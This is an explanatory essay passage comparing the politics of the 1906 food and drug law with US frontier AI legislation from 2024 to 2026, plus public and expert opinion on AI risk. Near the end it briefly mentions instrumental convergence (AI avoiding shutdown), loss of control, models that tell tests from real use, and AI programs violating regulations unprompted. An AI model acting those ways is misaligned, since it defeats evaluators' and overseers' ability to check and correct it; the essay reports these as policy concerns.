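The dates support only part of this account. The Senate had been the main obstacle, since the House had already passed the bill twice. The Senate voted for it on February 21, the same month the novel appeared as a book, and after Adams's articles and Roosevelt's message. The meat scandal mattered more in June, when the House leaders were about to let the bill lapse and Roosevelt called in the Speaker to insist on a vote.

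Law and Libecap tested the influence of the press by comparing the Senate votes of 1903 and 1906. In 1903, senators from states with large medicine industries or blended whiskey production were less likely to vote yes. By 1906 neither effect was statistically clear. Support for the temperance union, measured by the dues it collected, had no clear effect in 1903 but a strong one in 1906, when senators from states with dues one standard deviation above the average were about 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes.

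This fits the idea that the magazines roused the reformers and made it politically damaging to side with the medicine makers, but the test has a weakness. Law and Libecap's reported averages show that they put senators who did not vote in the same group as those who voted no. In 1906, 22 of the 26 senators in that group had not voted. Their result therefore reflects who turned up to support the bill more than who opposed it. In *Media versus Special Interests*, Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2013) studied more votes on regulation from the period and also found that muckraking magazines affected how members of Congress voted.

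Historians also disagree about whom the law was meant to serve. It may have protected buyers who could not test their own food, helped some firms against cheaper rivals, or enlarged Wiley's bureau with the help of journalists who wanted readers. Law and Libecap find some support for all three. Straight-whiskey states favoured the bill in both years, before and after the exposures, so a business motive was present throughout. Wiley and others had spent two decades building the coalition, and the magazine exposures seem to have determined when it won.

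### A shared account or a broken silence?

The magazines did not give Americans one agreed account of food and drugs. Scientists still disagreed about preservatives, distillers and blenders called each other's whiskey impure, and southern members of Congress denied that it had the power to act. Representative Mann of Illinois said that many people who wrote to Congress asked for the Senate's version of the bill because they thought it was the one that covered narcotics, when only the House's version did. He hinted that the Proprietary Association had spread the mistake.

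Few people read *The Jungle* itself. It had sold about 150,000 copies by 1922, and the country had more than 80 million people when the book came out. Most must have heard about the meat from newspapers, which published the investigators' report as soon as Roosevelt released it.

Magazines reported what newspapers had left out about medicines. A reader in Massachusetts could not have learned from the local papers that the legislature had debated the medicines people kept at home. *Collier's* reported the debate and explained why the papers had not. This was enough to affect votes, because a senator could no longer count on his constituents not hearing about the issue. There had been no similar silence about food, which sellers had long argued over in public.

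### False cures

Before the Act passed, the Proprietary Association warned against judging medicines by whether they worked. If the government did that, the association asked, "why not regulate traffic in theology"? American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad* quotes the question.

The makers did best on this point. The Act banned false or misleading statements on labels, but in a 1911 case about a supposed cancer cure, the Supreme Court decided that the ban covered only statements about what was in the bottle. A maker who listed the ingredients correctly could still promise to cure cancer. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which made false claims of cure illegal only if the government could prove fraud, so a seller could defend himself by saying he believed in his medicine.

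The Act also covered labels but not newspaper advertising. Law and Libecap conclude that the government never successfully regulated patent medicines under it, although these products had done the most to rouse the public. Wiley's bureau did better with food because manufacturers gained from cooperating with it. The bureau gave them technical advice and certified their products.

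## Frontier AI laws in the United States, 2024–2026

State legislatures acted on dangerous AI before Congress did, as they had on steamboats. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They *train* a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers until the model's output improves. Nobody writes the model's behaviour in advance, so even its makers have to test it to learn what it can do.

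In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, lists the dangers the bill was meant to prevent: automated crime, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. No such disaster had yet happened, so the bill's supporters had no equivalent of the *Moselle* to cite and relied on expert warnings instead. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies, who named dangers from misinformation to human extinction.

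### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 28 million hours, to reach the first limit. At $3.60 an hour, that chip time would cost $100 million, which is the second limit. With 10,000 such chips, the training would take about 116 days.

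As computing got cheaper, models could have passed the bill's computing limit without reaching its cost limit. If the hourly price of computing had halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would have cost $50 million and fallen outside the law. The bill required a state agency to update the definition every year from 2027. According to a letter from Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, no model that large publicly existed in early 2024. CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces the letter along with the bill's official summaries.

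Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and had to write a safety and security protocol. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which Fortune (2024) described as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state attorney general, and provide the full protocol and audit report to the attorney general on request. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. Employees who reported violations gained legal protection.

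Wiener weakened the bill in August to win support. He dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* links many of the changes to suggestions from Anthropic. On August 21 Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

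### Two arguments about big companies

The other sponsors were Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Supporters included Musk, an ironworkers' union council, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's manufacturers and several technology trade associations opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta.

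Both sides said they were protecting small companies from large ones. Economic Security California argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and models that everyone else needed. The bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute but said the safety rules would favour the largest existing developers and reduce the number of new ones. Wiener replied that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties. He was right about companies that used other firms' models. A company training its own covered model would have had to pay for audits, though their cost would have been small compared with $100 million of computing.

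The industry associations also objected to a patchwork of state rules because federal agencies were already writing testing guidelines. Several California Democrats in Congress, including former Speaker of the House Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, so the dispute split Democrats as well as the industry.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Forty-six Democrats and two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted yes. The other 16 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats voted no or did not vote. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 votes to 9. Few Republican senators can have voted yes, since Democrats held 31 seats and Republicans nine, though Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan. In June, an Assembly committee's eight Democrats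 had approved the bill while all three of its Republicans were absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*.

### The governor's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider where a company used a model, so a harmless use of a large model would face the same strict standards as a dangerous one.

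The first objection has some merit. Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing. But a law that covered every model would have applied to thousands of small developers, whom opponents said they wanted to protect. The second objection does not account for part of the danger the bill addressed, because a thief who steals a model, or a customer who misuses it, decides where it is used.

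An override needed two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 fell six short, and the legislature let the veto stand.

### SB 53 and the disappearing Republicans

Newsom had asked a group of experts to propose an alternative to SB 1047. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but did not endorse any bill, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener then built the report's recommendations into a new bill, SB 53.

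SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and put its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute.

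SB 53 omits SB 1047's outside audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak safety plan and following it. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He had objected to a threshold based on size in SB 1047 but accepted one in SB 53, so the lighter duties seem to have mattered more to him than the threshold.

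LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a unanimous Senate vote of 37 to 0 on May 28, 2025. Democrats held 30 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted yes. Brian Jones, the Republican leader, had already supported the bill in committee. But senators cast those votes before the expert group reported, when the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added the safety disclosures in July. The Assembly then passed the bill by 59 votes to 7, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists only four Republicans in favor. When the bill returned to the Senate on September 13, it passed by 29 votes to 8 (California State Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025). If the eight opponents were all Republicans, at least five of them had voted for the earlier version.

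Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes. OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for federal rules instead, but both responded favourably after Newsom signed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, continued to criticise state regulation. Most of the companies that accepted the law were already publishing safety plans, so it required little more of them and obliged their rivals to publish them too.

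### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. The bill would have required developers of very costly frontier models to write safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

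New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. California's SB 1047 contained similar duties but attracted much less Republican support. Party alone therefore does not explain why Californian Republicans did not back that bill in similar numbers.

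Technology companies and investors asked New York Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. She negotiated changes instead, and signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature adopt them. The revised law removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version while asking for a federal law.

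By then the two largest states to act had similar requirements, which weakened the complaint that state laws formed a patchwork. Meanwhile the European Union, which had gone furthest in regulating AI, postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment in force since July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

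### Ninety-nine to one

The companies' other strategy was preemption. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had.

In 1906, food manufacturers had wanted one federal rule to replace many state ones. The ban proposed in 2025 would have removed state AI rules without a federal replacement. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter in the Senate, argued that conflicting state laws would help China overtake the United States. Under the Senate's version, states that enforced their AI laws would have lost federal broadband funding.

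The opposition included 17 Republican governors, who saw an attack on states' rights, and attorneys general from both parties, who did not want to lose their power to act against fraud and harm to children. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, also wanted to protect her state's law against AI companies copying musicians' voices. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions, then decided the exceptions were too weak and offered an amendment to remove the ban.

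Early on July 1 the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no. Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. But the vote killed the measure, and the coalition against it held even though its members had different views of AI. A senator who wanted strict safety laws and a governor who simply disliked orders from Washington could both support leaving the states alone. Their agreement was about who could regulate, and it left open what any state should require.

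The next table compares the main votes. The last column gives the minimum number of Republican yes votes, assuming every Democrat voted yes. The number is exact for the two California Assembly votes and the US Senate vote.

| Measure | Chamber and date | Yes | No | Fewest Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California Senate, May 2024 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| SB 1047 | California Assembly, August 2024 | 48 | 16 | 2 |
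| SB 1047 | California Senate, August 2024 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| SB 53, early version | California Senate, May 2025 | 37 | 0 | 7 |
| SB 53 | California Assembly, September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 4 |
| SB 53 | California Senate, September 2025 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| RAISE Act | New York Senate, June 2025 | 58 | 1 | 17 |
| RAISE Act | New York Assembly, June 2025 | 119 | 22 | 16 |
| Removing the ban on state laws | US Senate, July 2025 | 99 | 1 | 52 |

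### An order that cannot repeal a law

House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but could not find the votes. On December 11 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with such laws. The order directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

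A president can give orders to federal officials but cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override a state law, as can an agency if Congress has given it the power. A court can strike one down, for example if the law interferes too much with trade between states. Companies have to obey a state law until one of these things happens. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the week after Trump's order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

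Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a bargain on June 4, 2026, when they released a draft law that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the federal government would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The 269-page draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

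The draft would have required two audits a year, more than either state did. But unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze on state laws, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of them had helped write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Some people who wanted stronger rules thus opposed the draft mainly because they would lose state protections, and others mainly because they thought the federal rules were too weak.

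In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who refused would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill did not become law.

### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

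Much of the cross-party activity took place outside legislatures. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts and industry leaders signed it, which they could do without supporting any particular law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among them, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year.

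In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task, until most scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and President Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Other signers included Prince Harry and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

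Some signers feared extinction, and others mainly feared unemployment or the power of technology companies. Unlike the 2023 sentence, the statement proposed a measure, but an official could not have enforced it as written. It gave no test for when a company had begun to develop superintelligence and did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed. SB 1047's count of operations was a cruder test of danger, but a company could work out whether it had passed 10^26 operations. The signers had agreed on a general direction, but it remains unclear how many would have agreed on a specific limit.

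On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees made a narrower request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The letter left open when governments should use these tools to slow development, which made it easier to sign for people who disagreed about how close the danger was. An employee might also want a government limit because no company can safely stop alone if its competitors carry on, much as no steamboat owner had wanted to be the only one paying for trained engineers.

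### The chief executives and the critics

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. The government would be able to block a training run it considered too risky. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

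Amodei's plan went well beyond SB 1047, which Anthropic had supported only cautiously. That bill would have let the attorney general go to court, but it would not have required companies to get official approval before training or releasing a model. Amodei's plan also had an advantage over the superintelligence statement, because it consisted of duties that Congress could write into law and inspectors could check.

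David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls its own regulation and uses it to keep out competitors, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic could afford the costs of outside testing more easily than a new company could, and the large meat packers of 1906 had also found inspection useful. But a waiting period would most affect the company with the strongest model, and Anthropic was one of the leaders. Sacks's charge is therefore stronger against the testing and paperwork than against the delay. Even where he is right about the motive, a rule that suits Anthropic could make AI safer.

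People who feared AI also attacked Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and criticised its decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

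A researcher who thinks Anthropic is too reckless and an accelerationist who thinks its warnings are insincere can both sign such a sentence, but they would want opposite laws. The Center's political arm had sponsored SB 1047, so the dispute also divided two organisations that had supported that bill. People on both sides still wanted limits on frontier AI, but disagreed over whether a company building the technology could be trusted to help write them.

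### Money for the midterms

Both the industry and its critics prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped start a political fund called Leading the Future, which favored a single national policy over state rules. The fund said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta set up its own funds to support friendly candidates in state elections.

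In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption without a strong federal standard. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, ran it. The gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. Both groups had separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans. Public First Action's early advertisements praised Blackburn, who had led the fight against the ban on state laws.

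Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first major target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. But its advertisements to Democratic voters attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that worked for the immigration authorities, instead of his AI bill. Joe Lonsdale, one of the fund's donors, had co-founded Palantir. Because the advertisements avoided his AI bill, the campaign against him could not show whether voters in the district wanted AI regulation, though it could still discourage other politicians from sponsoring similar bills.

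### Congress in December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a safety law for frontier AI nor a general override of state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but that the election result could still lead to a federal standard.

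Democrats will not be able to pass such a standard on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means Republican support, and Trump can veto any bill. But a Democratic majority can keep a preemption bill from reaching a vote. Technology companies that want to replace the state laws will therefore need to offer Democrats a federal rule they consider strong enough, which the June 2026 draft did not do.

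## What the public and experts believe about AI danger

A federal AI standard will need votes from both parties, so it matters how far apart their voters are. Republican and Democratic voters trust very different news outlets. They disagree about how fast AI should develop, but much less about whether it needs safety rules.

### Fox, CNN and the Weather Channel

YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,102 adult citizens about 48 news outlets. In the previous month, 58 percent of Republicans had got news from Fox News, and no other outlet had reached 25 percent of them. Democrats used a wider range of outlets, with just under half getting news from CNN and a third or more from each of ABC, NBC, CBS and the *New York Times*.

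YouGov measured *net trust*, the share of people who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. CNN's net trust was 85 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and Fox's was 85 points higher among Republicans. Only ten of the 48 outlets had positive net trust in both parties, including the Weather Channel and several business publications, such as *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal*. *Forbes* and the *Journal* were the only two of 30 sources to pass a similar test by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, according to the Associated Press (2025).

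Measured trust in news depends heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,193 adults. Gallup's figures come from Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026). The lowest figures come from the Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026), part of a yearly survey of 48 markets. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives the same survey's figure for Americans on the political right.

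| Survey, 2026 | What counted as trust | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | "A lot of" or "some" trust in information from national news organisations | 62 | 73 | 50 |
| Gallup | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the mass media | 33 | 50 | 22 |
| Reuters Institute | Trusting the news most of the time | 25 | – | 15 (right-leaning) |

In Pew's surveys, 83 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans trusted national news in 2016, a gap of 13 points. The gap grew to 43 points by June 2021 and shrank to 23 by September 2026. Gallup found a gap of 43 points in 2025 and 28 a year later, and Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the overall rise in trust mainly to Republicans.

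Some of the change may reflect who controls the news. After Skydance took over CBS's parent company, it made Bari Weiss, founder of a conservative opinion site, editor-in-chief of CBS News. YouGov then found that Democrats' net trust in CBS had fallen by 32 points in a year.

Democrats and Republicans differ less over local news. Pew found that 81 percent of Democrats and 69 percent of Republicans trust it. But a local paper can rarely report on a dangerous AI model as the Cincinnati papers reported on the *Moselle*, because there is usually no local event to cover, though it can report on the data centres that run the models. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 49 percent opposed a new data centre in their area, while 21 percent supported one.

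### Concern by party

In 2021 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), only 31 percent of Democrats in 2021 said the growing use of AI made them "more concerned than excited". By June 2025, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans said so in a survey of 5,023 adults.

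The parties differ more on the pace of AI development. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, and found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Democrats are also now more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, the reverse of 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a February survey of 5,119 adults with one from 2024. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The figures are now 61 and 74 percent. The most likely reason is that a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican is now. Distrust of AI companies was about 60 percent in each party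 in 2024, but has since risen to 65 percent among Democrats and fallen to 53 percent among Republicans.

Neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better equipped to deal with AI. A politician of either party could therefore still take up AI safety without seeming to adopt the other party's cause.

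### Agreement on safety rules

The party gap is smaller on regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports that 66 percent of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent want less. Even the heaviest users of AI want more regulation. In a Fox News poll, 80 percent put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

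The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and chose which proposals to test, so the poll probably overstates support. Of those polled, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Voters preferred required safety standards to both a ban and no regulation. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal, which is consistent with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws.

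The Program for Public Consultation (2026), based at the University of Maryland, found that 77 percent favoured working towards an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI. The programme briefs people before asking for their views. Its briefing a year earlier, for example, stated that some AI programs had violated regulations without being instructed to (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). The results therefore better reflect what people think after reading about AI than what they think now.

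| Opinion | Source | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Gottfried and colleagues | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator Research | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues | 65 | 53 | 12 |
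| Protecting the public comes before innovation | Fox News | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88 | 83 | 5 |
| The US should seek a treaty on large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation | 82 | 78 | 4 |

The smallest gaps may not be real, because a sample of 1,007 voters contains perhaps 350 from each party, and chance alone could produce a five-point difference between groups of that size. A 22-point gap in a sample twice as large is almost certainly real.

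On some of these questions age matters more than party. In the Fox News poll, 66 percent of voters under 30 and 88 percent of those aged 65 or over put protecting the public first. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 or over. Worrying about a technology evidently does not always make people want the government to control it.

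### How wording and cost change the answer

Polls in 2026 produced very different estimates of how many Americans fear that AI could wipe out humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27 percent called extinction from AI likely.

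These answers are compatible, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something unlikely. More surprisingly, Jain found that only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some may have answered without much thought. Others may think their vote would not change the outcome.

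People also agree with statements that seem to conflict. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that in a survey about the use of AI in science and technology, 69.5 percent expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent expected valuable ones, so campaigners on either side could cite a majority. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21 percent expected both.

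Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of respondents wanted independent safety standards for AI companies even at the price of slower progress, and 9 percent did not. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Poll results change when the question mentions other countries. Balara (2025) reports that in a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk, and respondents were split. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

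Many people who would not support an outright ban on building superintelligent AI seem willing to support a test that companies have to pass first. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 percent said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it was controllable.

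The polls show broad support for safety standards, but that support is much weaker if Americans expect a rival country to gain from them. This gives opponents of a bill an incentive to talk about China.

### What experts disagree about

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), was conducted in late 2023, before most of the abilities of current systems existed. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. More than two-thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or something similarly bad.

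Experts are sensitive to wording as well. Those asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others were asked how likely this was to happen *because people could not control AI*, and their median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine. These figures are better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than they are of its size.

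Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that people could control, and the other as an agent that might escape control. Only 21 percent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such arguments. Studying the arguments may make experts more worried, or experts who already worry may be more likely to study them.

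Experts who disagree about AI danger can still agree on rules. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society slowly, like electricity, because organisations take decades to adopt new tools. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described automated AI research leading within a few years to systems that could kill everyone. Later that year the two groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which both favoured transparency, auditing and more government capacity to track AI development. People who expect catastrophe want these measures for early warning, while others may want them for evidence to settle the argument.

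The nearest thing to an official summary of expert opinion is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, published in February 2026, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving at some of them. It also found that models could more often tell a test from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring. It reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

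More than 30 governments nominated members of the report's advisory panel, but *Time* reported that the United States declined to endorse the second edition. An American legislator who distrusts international bodies could therefore dismiss that edition more easily than the first.

### Who tests the models

Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

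Two government institutes test frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science department. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements to see models before release. Public funding protects them from the companies' influence but leaves them vulnerable to a change of government, as the steamboat supervisors were after 1853.

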